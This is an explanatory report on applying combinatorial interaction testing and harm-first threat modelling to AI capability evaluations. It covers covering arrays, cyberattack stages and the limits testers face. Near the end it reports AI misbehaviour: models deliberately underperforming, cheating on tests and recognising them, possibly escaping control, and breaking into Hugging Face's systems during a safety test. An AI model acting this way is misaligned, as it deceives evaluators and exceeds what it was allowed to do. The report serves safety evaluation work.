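Software developers faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) point out in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values has 10^20 possible settings, but most budgets cover only a few hundred tests. Developers therefore use combinatorial interaction testing, in which each test exercises many combinations at once and the tests together cover every combination up to a certain size. This works very well for settings that a tester can switch on and off, but less well for skills, mainly because no task can use hundreds of skills at once.

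### Covering every pair with a few tests

A covering array can take the form of a table with one column for each setting and one row for each test. The earlier example covered all pairs of three on/off switches in four tests. No smaller number would do, because each pair has four states and one test shows only one of them. This version, which is easier to extend, turns everything on in the first test and a single setting, A, B or C, in each of the others:

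| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on |
| 2 | on | off | off |
| 3 | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | off | on |

A and B are both on in test 1. Test 2 has A on and B off, test 3 has A off and B on, and test 4 has both off. The same four tests also cover all four combinations for each of the other two pairs.

The same method works for much longer lists of settings. The first test still has every setting on, and each setting is also on in its own group of the remaining tests. The groups are all the same size and no two are identical, so no group contains another. For any two settings, each is therefore on in at least one test where the other is off. If each group has fewer than half of the remaining tests, there is also a test in which both are off. With 14 tests, 13 remain after the first, and they form C(13,6) = 1,716 different groups of six. Fourteen tests can therefore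 cover all of the roughly two million states of the pairs among 1,000 settings.

Thirteen tests are too few, because they can cover at most 792 settings. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that r tests can cover all pairs among at most C(r − 1, ⌈r/2⌉) on/off settings, where ⌈r/2⌉ is half of r rounded up. Gyula Katona and, separately, Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer proved this in the 1970s. By this rule, 24 tests are enough for a million settings.

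Covering larger combinations takes more tests, but still far fewer than there are combinations. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of 34 on/off settings, which have about 17 billion possible configurations. It takes 33 tests to cover all combinations of three settings. If each setting has v values, the number of tests needed to cover all combinations of k settings grows in proportion to v^k times the logarithm of the total number of settings. The number of tests therefore rises quickly with k but slowly with the total number of settings.

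Real systems also rule out some combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a choice of operating system, browser, network and database. Two of its 36 configurations are impossible, and nine tests cover every pair of options found in the other 34. Serra and colleagues note that forbidden pairs make it much harder to find the smallest set of tests, although quick methods often find it anyway.

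### How many settings it takes to cause a failure

Covering all pairs is a good strategy only if few failures require three or more particular settings. NIST began studying this in 1999. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions. They compared their counts with earlier ones for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later added network security software and TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table gives the percentage of failures that a given number of conditions or fewer can trigger.

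| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

In the TCAS study, researchers planted the errors themselves. The other failures occurred naturally.

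No failure needed more than six conditions, but the share that needed more than two ranged from 3% for medical devices to 47% for TCAS. Testing every pair of conditions is therefore not enough for critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes covering all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but warns that no method guarantees finding every defect.

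These figures include only failures that someone noticed and could explain. Only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices came with enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions would be rare and hard to reproduce, so it is the kind most likely to be missing. But some browser and server reports were unclear about which conditions mattered, and the researchers counted cautiously, so some of the high counts may be overestimates.

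Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that the pattern may come from how people write programs. Programs check conditions to determine which code runs next, and most checks involve few variables. Among 7,685 checks in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 98% involved at most three. But in most of the systems, failures involved more variables than these checks did, so this explains only part of the pattern.

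### Combinations in tests of machine learning

Researchers who adapted the method to machine learning had to decide what counts as a setting. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes three choices. DeepCT covers combinations of active neurons in the network, LV-CIT covers combinations of labels an image can have, such as "dog" and "car", and CIT4DNN covers combinations of features in a compressed description of the image that another network has learned. The same image classifier could have a few dozen settings or many thousands, depending on the choice.

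*TestifAI*, cited earlier on covering arrays, uses prediction instead of coverage. Arif and colleagues altered the inputs to five image and language models, for example by changing the brightness or adding typing errors. Three kinds of alteration at six levels each, including "none", give 216 configurations. The researchers ran the 91 with at most two alterations and trained another model on the results to predict the other 125. With four kinds of alteration, they would need to run only 171 of 1,296.

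Over 90% of the estimates for the 216 configurations were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy. Arif and colleagues report an error below 7% for averages over groups of configurations, although it reached about 11 points for one task when all three alterations were at level three or higher. They acknowledge that the estimates may be wrong when three alterations interact in a way that pairs don't reveal, and suggest adding a few three-way tests where a tester suspects this.

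These predictions are about average accuracy across inputs, and an average can hide many exceptions. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) counted such exceptions in models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the picture in five ways and the wording of the question in five ways, at four strengths each, which gives 20 versions of each and 400 combinations. They ran every combination for 1,500 questions on four models, so they could check what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

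Two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, correctly answered 540 and 658 of the questions, respectively, both in their original form and under all 40 single alterations. They got 29% and 26% of these questions wrong under at least one combination of alterations, although they failed only about 0.5% of the combined tests. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question had a few wrong characters, but answered "brown" with both alterations.

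Whether a failure like this involves two settings or four depends on how the tester describes it. If the two settings are the picture version and the question version, each has 20 altered values, and covering every pair takes all 400 combinations. Wan and Wang also tried four settings: the type and strength of the picture alteration, and the type and strength of the question alteration. Twenty-five tests then cover every pair, but they can miss a failure that occurs only when slight blur is combined with a moderate number of wrong characters, because that failure depends on all four settings.

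| How the tester chose 25 combinations | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering all pairs of four settings | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Most frequent failures in other models first | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than chance but worse than trying the strongest alterations. Results from other models were the best guide, which is encouraging for developers who kept detailed results from earlier versions of a model. Even so, a fifth of the vulnerable questions passed all 25 tests.

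### Ten skills at a time

A covering array for on/off settings can be small because each test turns on many settings. In the 14 tests for 1,000 settings, each setting is on in seven tests, so an average test has 500 settings on. If the settings were skills, testers would have to write tasks that need an average of 500 skills at once.

The earlier minimum of 110 tasks for all pairs of 100 skills assumed a more realistic ten skills per task. In general, a task that uses at most ten skills contains at most C(10,k) of the k-way combinations, so covering all of them takes at least this many tasks:

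C(N,k) / C(10,k)

Mathematicians call such a set of tasks a covering design. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) defines it as a family of equal-sized blocks in which every smaller group of a given size appears in at least one block. The table applies the formula to O\*NET's 35 skills, to lists of 100 and 1,000 skills, and to ESCO's 13,939 entries.

| Skills on the list | Tasks to cover all pairs | Tasks to cover all sets of three | Tasks to cover all sets of five |
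|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 14 | 55 | 1,289 |
| 100 | 110 | 1,348 | 298,760 |
| 1,000 | 11,100 | about 1.4 million | 3.3 × 10^10 |
| 13,939 | about 2.2 million | 3.8 × 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^16 |

The real numbers are somewhat higher than these minimums because some combinations inevitably appear in more than one task. For example, 110 tasks could cover all pairs of 100 skills only if every pair appeared exactly once. A computer search in the 1980s showed that this is impossible, but fewer than 150 tasks are enough.

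Going from 100 on/off settings to 1,000 raises the number of tests needed to cover all pairs from 10 to 14, but going from 100 skills to 1,000 raises the minimum number of tasks from 110 to 11,100. Whether a developer can achieve coverage therefore depends on how finely the list divides skills. Wan and Wang collected 2.6 million short answers from their four models, so a well-funded developer could run 300,000 or even 1.4 million tasks if they were equally short and software could grade them. No developer could run 33 billion. If experts have to write the tasks, even 11,100 is a lot, more than eight times as many as professionals wrote for GDPval.

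The number of tasks grows roughly as (N/s)^k, where N is the number of skills on the list and s is the number each task uses, here ten. Splitting skills into kinds therefore increases the number of tasks needed, while splitting them into inseparable parts barely changes it. If a tester splits each of 100 skills into three, the list grows to 300 items and 44,850 pairs in either case. If the three are kinds, a task still uses ten items, so covering all pairs takes at least 997 tasks instead of 110. If they are inseparable parts, a task uses 30 items, and the minimum is 104.

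The 2012 thesis *Covering Arrays with Row Limit* generalises covering arrays to tests that each set only a limited number of factors. A tester could apply this to skills that come in several kinds by treating each skill as a factor and its kinds as the values. A task might then use translation from Korean with nine other skills and leave out the rest of the list.

Longer tasks also reduce the number needed, because an agent on a long job may use 30 skills instead of ten. The minimum for 1,000 skills then falls to 1,149 tasks for all pairs and about 41,000 for all sets of three, but it is still about 58 million for all sets of five.

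When an agent fails a task that combines many skills, the tester doesn't know which skills were responsible. Software testers narrow this down by looking for combinations that appear in failed tests but in no successful ones, and by running extra tests. That works when failures are rare. If a model fails half of its 30-skill tasks for ordinary reasons, those failures will hide the unusual ones, and an early mistake may stop the agent before it reaches the later skills. Tasks also have to be realistic, and many random sets of 30 skills don't belong together in any job. Leaving out unrealistic combinations reduces the number to cover, but it also makes the rest harder to fit into a few tasks.

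### Skills that a tester cannot switch off

A software tester can turn a setting off and be sure that it is off. An AI tester has less control over skills, because the model may do a task without the skill it was meant to call for, or use a skill that nobody asked for. The model could use some of the most worrying skills, such as recognising a test, in any task.

A tester could argue that covering designs need only the "on" half of the table. If the goal is to see every pair of skills used together, any other skills the model uses only add to the coverage. The tester does need to know which skills the model used. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a tool that measures how many combinations an existing set of tests covers, and a tester could apply the same calculation to labelled transcripts of a model's work. The result would depend on the accuracy of the labels, which have been unreliable when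 language models produced them.

Covering arrays apply directly to the things agent testers can switch on and off, such as tools, permissions and installed files. For the 651 add-on packages that Wang and colleagues checked, 13 installations would cover every pair in all four states (both installed, only the first, only the second, and neither). But installing two packages together doesn't make an agent use both. To observe a dangerous pair in action, the tester would still have to give the agent a task that needs both packages, and one task can use only a limited number of them.

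### What one success shows

Conventional software usually gives the same result for the same inputs, so one test of a combination shows how it handles those inputs. A language model can give different answers to the same input. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that combinatorial methods increase the number of test cases without taking the statistical nature of AI systems into account. If a model fails on a certain pair of skills 10% of the time, a single test of that pair will miss the problem nine times out of ten.

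Testers can catch intermittent failures by repeating each combination. If a pair of skills fails 10% of the time, a tester needs 29 attempts at that pair for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The standard definition of a covering array already includes a number that specifies how many times each combination must appear. With 1,000 skills and ten skills per task, testing each pair 29 times raises the minimum from 11,100 tasks to 321,900. If the failure rate is 1%, each pair needs 299 attempts, and the minimum is about 3.3 million tasks.

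Random variation may also be a smaller problem than it seems. Wan and Wang set their models to always choose the most likely next word. When they reran tests on the two Qwen models, about 90% of the failures recurred, while fewer than 1% of comparable successes became failures. Developers can use the same setting in tests, although the results may not apply to products that choose words more randomly.

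Variety among tasks is harder to deal with, because two skills can meet in countless tasks and a success on one is weak evidence about the others. Software testers have a similar problem with settings that can take any number, such as a temperature. They divide the range into classes and assume that one value can stand for its whole class. A pair of skills is a very broad class. The riskiest pair in *M3-Test* was blur with keyboard errors, and for Qwen2.5-VL it caused failures in only 4% of cases where each alteration was harmless alone. A tester who tried that pair on one question would probably have seen nothing wrong, and would have needed about 73 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Using a different task for each repetition, instead of running the same one 29 times, covers some of this variety without adding runs.

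More tasks also mean more answers to grade. Software testers call the need to know the right result the oracle problem, and Kuhn, Kacker and Lei note that a thousand test inputs help little without the right results to compare against. When Wan and Wang rechecked 71 of their most fragile failures by hand, they upheld 57, or 80%, after settling disputes about synonyms and format. Graders of open-ended writing disagree more. The easiest solution in software is to check only for crashes and other obvious faults, and some dangerous agent behaviour is almost as easy to detect. For example, a program can check whether a private file has left the computer, whichever skills the agent used to send it.

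### The missing failure data

Software testers can justify stopping at four-way or six-way combinations because they have counted how many conditions it took to cause each of hundreds of real failures. No comparable counts exist for skills. Researchers have found failures that need two skills or two instructions, such as when models struggle with questions that mix common sense and arithmetic, but they were looking for pairs, so their results don't show how many failures need three or more.

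The software figures may not carry over to language models. If failures in software involve few settings partly because programmers write simple checks, there is no reason to expect the same of a neural network, in which nobody wrote the checks and almost every number can affect the output. The closest case in the early data is Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, though it was still conventional software with rules that people had written. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo report that tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80% of planning errors of two kinds but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interface.

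Supporters of the method can point out that failures that require many conditions are rare in any system because the conditions rarely coincide. If each of five skills appears in a tenth of all tasks, independently of the others, all five appear together in one task in 100,000. The success of *TestifAI* is also some evidence that interactions among three or four alterations add little to average error. But a rare failure with serious consequences is still possible, especially if someone is looking for a combination that causes one.

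Developers could collect the missing data from the failures they already record in testing and use. For each failure, they could remove or simplify one part of the task at a time until the model succeeds, then count the skills in the smallest version it still fails. The count would depend on how broadly the developer's list defines each skill, since a task that combines three narrow skills may combine only two broad ones. Developers would therefore have to publish their lists with the results. With a few hundred cases, about as many as the NASA study had, a developer with a list of 1,000 skills could judge whether 11,100 tasks would catch most of the known kinds of failure or whether it would take 1.4 million.

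## How testers of dangerous capabilities choose what to test

People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities usually start from a harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, rather than from a list of skills. They work backwards to what an attacker or a model would have to do to cause it. Then they test each stage separately, or give the model the whole task and see how far it gets. This method needs far fewer tests than a search through combinations of skills, but someone has to think of the harm first.

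Engineers in other fields have long worked this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes fault tree analysis, which begins with one undesired outcome, such as a system failure, and traces only the combinations of causes that could lead to it.

### From a harm to a set of capabilities

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. It calls the result a critical capability level. A model that reaches one needs extra protection against theft and misuse.

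A minimal set of capabilities can be a combination of skills. For example, Grey and Segerie warn in their textbook chapter about deception combined with situational awareness. A list of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs, and a tester with only the list would have no reason to try this one first. Google tracks nearly the same pair as a single item, "stealth and situational awareness", because a model with both might escape human control.

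### The harms that companies name

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve AI companies. It found that nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. It lists three harms as the most common, and the table counts them in METR's summaries of the twelve policies.

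| Harm | Policies that cover it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 10 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |

Companies that name the same harm may test for different things. One of Magic's criteria for cyberattacks is a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Meta divides cyberattacks, which some policies treat as one item, into three outcomes: the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, the automated discovery and use of zero-days, and large-scale fraud.

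Companies have also changed their lists. Anthropic (2026) says it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels in March 2025. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for automated research, which either of two findings can trigger. The other three cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and none of the four is specifically about cyberattacks.

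Google's April 2026 version added "tracked" levels for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, written to meet new legal requirements, that covers areas including harmful manipulation and loss of control.

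The thresholds often describe a result without specifying which skills produce it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days and develop working attacks on them in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model that did either would cross the threshold whichever skills it combined, so the tester wouldn't need to list them.

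### From a catalogue of attacks to a few stages

Cybersecurity has a detailed catalogue that testers could use as a skill list. ATT&CK, which the nonprofit MITRE maintains, describes how real attackers behave. Its tactics are goals, such as getting into a network, and its techniques are ways of achieving them. Sub-techniques are narrower versions of a technique. For example, phishing with a harmful attachment is a sub-technique of phishing. The table shows how many of each the October 2026 release contains for attacks on organisations' networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE lists attacks on mobile devices and industrial control systems separately.

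| Level | N | C(N,5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 3,003 |
| Techniques | 227 | 4.8 × 10^9 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | 2.1 × 10^11 |

Evaluators don't try to cover these billions of combinations. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the parts of an attack where AI would save the attacker the most. They reviewed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. From these cases and other records of attacks, they chose seven representative types, such as phishing and malware, favouring those that are common, cause serious harm and would probably become easier with AI.

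They then divided attacks into seven stages, following a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin, and asked which stages take the most resources. Ten security experts at Google estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 major past attacks without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. The table shows how often each stage was a bottleneck and its average share of the resources.

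| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery (getting them to the target) | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation (using a weakness to get in) | 4 | 10% |
| Installation (securing lasting access) | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control (directing the attack remotely) | 3 | 6% |
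| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |

Thirteen attacks with seven stages each have 91 stages in total, and 34 of them were bottlenecks. A tester with limited time has good reason to start with those, because making a cheap stage cheaper hardly changes what an attacker can afford. The averages are rough, though. The average share for the last stage is 18%, but it falls to 11% without the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds.

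Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 challenges to test the skills that the bottlenecks require. Some cover a single weakness, while others simulate a whole network and usually require several skills. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now far out of date, but the breakdown of its results still shows why stages are useful. It solved 11 challenges overall, with a success rate of 40% on avoiding detection and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Evaluators had mostly focused on exploitation, so they could have missed the area where the model was most useful to an attacker.

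### Seven measurements instead of trillions of sets

The 227 techniques in ATT&CK form about 5.6 trillion sets of seven. A chain of seven stages needs only seven measurements, because its chance of success is

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_7

Here p_1 is the chance that the first stage succeeds, and each later p is the chance that its stage succeeds if all the earlier ones have. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

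| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 60% | 90% |
| Weaponization | 20% | 50% |
| Delivery | 80% | 80% |
| Exploitation | 20% | 40% |
| Installation | 80% | 80% |
| Command and control | 90% | 90% |
| Actions on objectives | 70% | 70% |
| Whole attack | 1.0% | 7.3% |

The model makes the attack 7.5 times as likely to succeed, and the increase comes entirely from three stages. A tester who measured only those three would get the same ratio.

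*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version of this calculation. The researchers criticise measuring capabilities in isolation because it ignores how those capabilities interact. Their nine models of cyberattacks multiply the chance of success by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the damage per successful attack. If a language model let each attacker try ten times as often without changing the chance of success, the expected damage would rise tenfold, but no test of the stages would show the increase.

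The simple calculation can also be badly wrong if attackers can try again. In the example, three independent tries at every stage would raise the chance of success with AI from 7.3% to 66%. Real attackers may not get three tries, since a failed attempt can alert the defenders, but a tester has to decide how many to allow.

### How finer stages change the estimate

The number of stages also affects the result. If an attacker succeeds at each of seven stages 90% of the time, the overall chance of success is 48%. A second tester splits each stage into three steps, tests the steps separately and finds that each works 90% of the time. Multiplying all 21 rates gives 11%. But if the three steps in a stage always fail together, for example because the same strong defence stops them all, the stage still succeeds 90% of the time. The correct figure is then 48%, more than four times the second tester's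 estimate.

The tester can avoid this mistake by measuring each step only in cases where the earlier ones have succeeded. Unrelated challenges don't provide that measurement, because each starts from a situation the tester has prepared. Murray, Quarks and colleagues represent their attacks as Bayesian networks, which can describe how one event changes the chances of another, but someone still has to supply those probabilities.

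Measurement errors cause a similar problem. If each result is typically off by 10% in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the final estimate is typically off by about 26% with seven stages and 46% with 21. But if the tester gives the model poor tools throughout, every result may be 10% too low. The final estimate is then 48% of the true value with seven stages and 11% with 21.

Testing the whole attack in a simulated network avoids the multiplication, but takes many attempts when success is rare. For a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once, a tester needs 40 attempts if the success rate is 7.3%, and about 300 if it is 1.0%. If every attempt fails, the overall score doesn't show how close the model came. Testing both the stages and the whole attack makes sense, because a large gap between the results would show that the stages affect one another.

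### Missing harms and missing routes

The main objection to harm-first testing is that it covers only harms someone has named. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators will probably overlook some threats, which malicious people or an autonomous model may exploit. It gives the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that people miss.

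Testing random combinations of skills could reveal a harm that nobody expected, but the tester would still have to recognise it, which is hard without some idea of what counts as harm. A developer could reserve part of its budget for this, but it could not work out how many tests to run from the total number of possible combinations.

There can also be more routes to a named harm than anyone has tested. Rodriguez and colleagues list between three and eight representative techniques for each stage, 32 in all. Choosing one per stage gives 30,720 routes. If each technique works equally well whatever came before it, 32 measurements are enough to predict the results of all the routes. Otherwise, a tester may have to run some routes in full. The same question of compositional redundancy arises with skills, but there it concerns billions of sets with no particular purpose instead of thousands of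 routes to one harm.

Choosing scenarios also involves combinations. Murray, Barrett and colleagues build theirs from lists of attackers, targets and methods. Five levels of attacker, ten kinds of target and ten methods would give 500 scenarios. The researchers say that modelling every scenario is neither possible nor necessary. They select the combinations they consider most relevant, so the result depends on their judgement.

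The number of combinations also depends on how finely a list divides an attack into stages. Murray, Quarks and colleagues worked with 14 ATT&CK tactics in 2025, and the October 2026 release has 15. The extra tactic raises the number of five-way combinations from 2,002 to 3,003. Whether a stage counts as a bottleneck is even more sensitive to how the stages are divided. Weaponization accounts for 36% of an attack's cost on average, but if the experts had divided it into four equal stages, each would account for about 9%. None would then count as a bottleneck in an average attack, although the attacker's costs would be the same.

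Harm-first lists are still easier to argue about than general lists of skills, because someone who thinks a stage is missing can point to a real attack that used it. There is no comparable test for whether a skill belongs on a general list of 1,000.

### What a failed test shows

A model that carries out an attack in a test can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. With a different set of tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several.

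If that were one stage in a chain, the new tools would make the whole attack about 14 times as likely to succeed. An error of that size matters more than most decisions about how to divide the attack into stages. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a task might still learn what it needs while doing the whole task, so a low score on each stage is weak evidence that the combination is safe.

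Some researchers think evaluators could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than any attacker at getting a model to do harmful things. One advantage evaluators may have is access to a version of the model without safety training, which outsiders can't get unless someone steals it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that acts on its own, because it may use abilities that no human knows how to bring out, or deliberately do badly on the test.

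Developers now face this problem with their own thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

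OpenAI responded by tightening security and monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing. Monitoring can catch a harmful action whichever skills led to it, so it covers some combinations that nobody thought to test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing cost of monitoring at about 20%.

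### Time, money and the number of combinations

Testers complain mainly about time, money and access. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, a July 2026 Axios article, reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Outside testers often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Larger tests also need more computing power, which is making some too expensive.

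Suppose a tester has five days, each attempt at a simulated attack takes six hours, and the connection allows four attempts at once. The tester could make 80 attempts. At 29 attempts per scenario, enough to catch most problems that occur 10% of the time, that would cover two scenarios, with 22 attempts left over. Reducing the list of skills from 1,000 to 100 wouldn't increase the number of attempts.

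Good tests can also be expensive to make. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. To do this responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Fifty tests with one flaw each would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone ran a model on them.

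Expert time is also scarce. Murray, Quarks and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts estimate how much AI would help attackers, but only for one of their nine scenarios. For the other eight, they used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

The number of skills a tester wants to combine determines whether the cost of each test or the number of combinations is the main limit. The table compares a $10 test with one that needs a $50,000 flaw, using the minimum numbers of ten-skill tasks from the covering designs described earlier.

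| What the tests cover | Tasks | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of 100 skills | 110 | $1,100 | $5.5 million |
| All pairs of 1,000 skills | 11,100 | $111,000 | $555 million |
| All sets of five from 1,000 skills | 3.3 × 10^10 | $330 billion | $1.7 quadrillion |

A developer can test every pair of skills if each test is cheap enough, but a long list has too many sets of five to test at either price. The dangerous-capability testers in these examples look for a few named harms rather than trying to cover every such set. They have too little time to test even those harms well, so cheaper tests and longer access would help them more than a shorter list of skills.

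Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short testing periods, limited access and high costs all arise because companies voluntarily let outsiders test their unreleased models, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He also said that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them, which more time alone would not fix.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm before release, during training or internal testing. A week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI's list of harms already included cyberattacks, but the test itself gave the models the opportunity to carry one out.
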